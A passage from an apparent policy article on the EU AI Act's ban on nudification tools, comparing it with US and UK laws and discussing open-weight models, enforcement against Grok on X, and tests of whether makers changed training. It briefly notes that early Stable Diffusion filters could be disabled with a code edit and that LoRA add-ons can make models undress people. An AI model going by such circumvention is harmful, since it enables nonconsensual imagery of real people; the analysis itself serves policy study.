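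Those fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, and losing its place in the app stores may matter more to it.

### Open-weight models and modified versions

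Releasing an image generator under an open-source licence does not exempt it from the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers weights alone, because Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not be a system until someone adds the software to run it. Alexandersson says in one place that it is not obvious the ban applies to weights alone, and in another that sharing weights adapted for undressing people is illegal. The second claim may be right, particularly if the weights come with an interface, but it is not explicit in the regulation.

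Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could switch off by changing a line or two of code. If such a change is significant, a publisher might comply by attaching a filter that it knows many people will remove. Otherwise, it has to make the weights themselves safer. The recitals' reference to reasonably foreseeable circumvention favours this stricter view. But they also say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how a system was released, and mention open-source releases, so a publisher that cannot recall old copies might only have to fix its next version.

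People who modify a model are in a weaker legal position. Suppose someone trains a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a model draws, to make a lawful image model undress people in photos. If that person offers the result as a working system, its intended purpose is prohibited, however little computing power the training took. Köver reports that someone who removes a model's safeguards is also liable, because the modified version counts as a new development. By contrast, almost no LoRA of this kind would reach the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifying a general-purpose model.

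AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, had warned lawmakers against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse. It argued that such liability would hold back research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. Placing liability on the person who modifies a model addresses much of that concern, but someone who uploads an add-on anonymously is hard to fine.

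### Removal duties and criminal offences

Other laws apply at different points, such as when an image is published or reported. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This removal requirement was not yet in force when Grok was posting large numbers of these images on X. Even now, X could comply by deleting each image on request while Grok kept making new ones, although the volume of requests might give the company a reason to stop Grok from generating them.

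The UK has used criminal law against people who make the images and against tools designed to make them. Besides the offence of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake, the government's Crime and Policing Bill contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse material. It covered electronic information as well as programs, so it would apply to a fine-tuned set of weights on a private computer. In January 2026 the government said it would also use the bill to ban nudification tools. Offences of this kind can apply to weights after someone has downloaded them, but they don't cover a general-purpose tool such as Grok because it wasn't designed for abuse.

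| Law | Who has to act | When it applies | Layers it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban (Article 5) | Firms that offer a system; deployers who use it to make the images | Before any image exists | All, but the firm chooses |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms | After publication and a request | None directly |
| DSA and UK Online Safety Act | Platforms | While the service runs | Mainly filters and access controls on the platform |
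| UK offence of creating intimate deepfakes | The person who makes or requests the image | When someone makes or requests it | None directly, though X responded with a block by country |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, holds or supplies one | Before any image exists | Training and fine-tuning of specialised models |

British platform rules have also become more specific. In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images. These measures concern distribution, so a private image generator could comply with all of them, or fall outside them, and still produce fake nude images of real people.

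### The first days of the ban

The Commission's first step also concerned distribution. On 2 December it sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep people from finding and downloading nudifier apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. An app store can only control access to an app, but removing the app may be quicker than finding its owner.

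National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. In Germany, enforcement is the responsibility of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act.

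Grok on X should fall under the Commission's authority, because the same regulation puts the Commission in charge of AI built into very large platforms. According to the recitals, examination of such a system starts with the platform's own DSA risk assessment, but X's reports left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate independently. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules.

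The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Companies may wait for the final version before making expensive changes, so a lack of retraining in the first months would be weak evidence about the ban's eventual effect.

### How to detect a change in the weights

The ban's effect on training is harder to prove than its effect on filters. A company can change its filters overnight in a single country, but a change to the model normally reaches users everywhere, because few companies would train a separate image model for Europe. If a new version of Grok refused to undress people in Texas as well as in Paris, European law might be the reason, but so might the American lawsuits against xAI. According to Vergnolle, one of those suits accuses the company of training on child abuse material. If a court accepted that accusation, it could press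 xAI to change its training data more directly than Article 5 does.

Open-weight image models offer the clearest test of whether makers have changed their training. Researchers could run versions from before and after December 2026 with all filters off, compare how easily each produces nude images of a real adult who has agreed to take part, and then measure how much fine-tuning restores the ability. If a newer model could not produce the images and fine-tuning did little to restore the ability, that would show that its maker had changed the training.

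Companies filtered training images long before the ban, so the maker's reasons for filtering would still need checking. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, then loosened the filter within weeks because the filter had also removed too many ordinary pictures of people. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image models. Its publisher later released a cleaned version.

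Removing abuse images from the training data is also not enough to stop a model from making them. A model that has learned from pictures of clothed children and of naked adults may be able to combine the two. To prevent this, a provider would have to keep one of those categories out of the training data, which is harder than deleting known illegal files. If a provider began doing so for its next model and cited Article 5 in its documentation, that would be much better evidence than another refusal message.

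Outsiders cannot freely run the equivalent test for child abuse material, because making the images is a crime even for research. The regulation allows such testing where national law provides a defence, and the British government proposed letting authorised bodies test whether models can make such images. Most evidence about that part of the ban will therefore come from authorities and approved testers, if they publish it.
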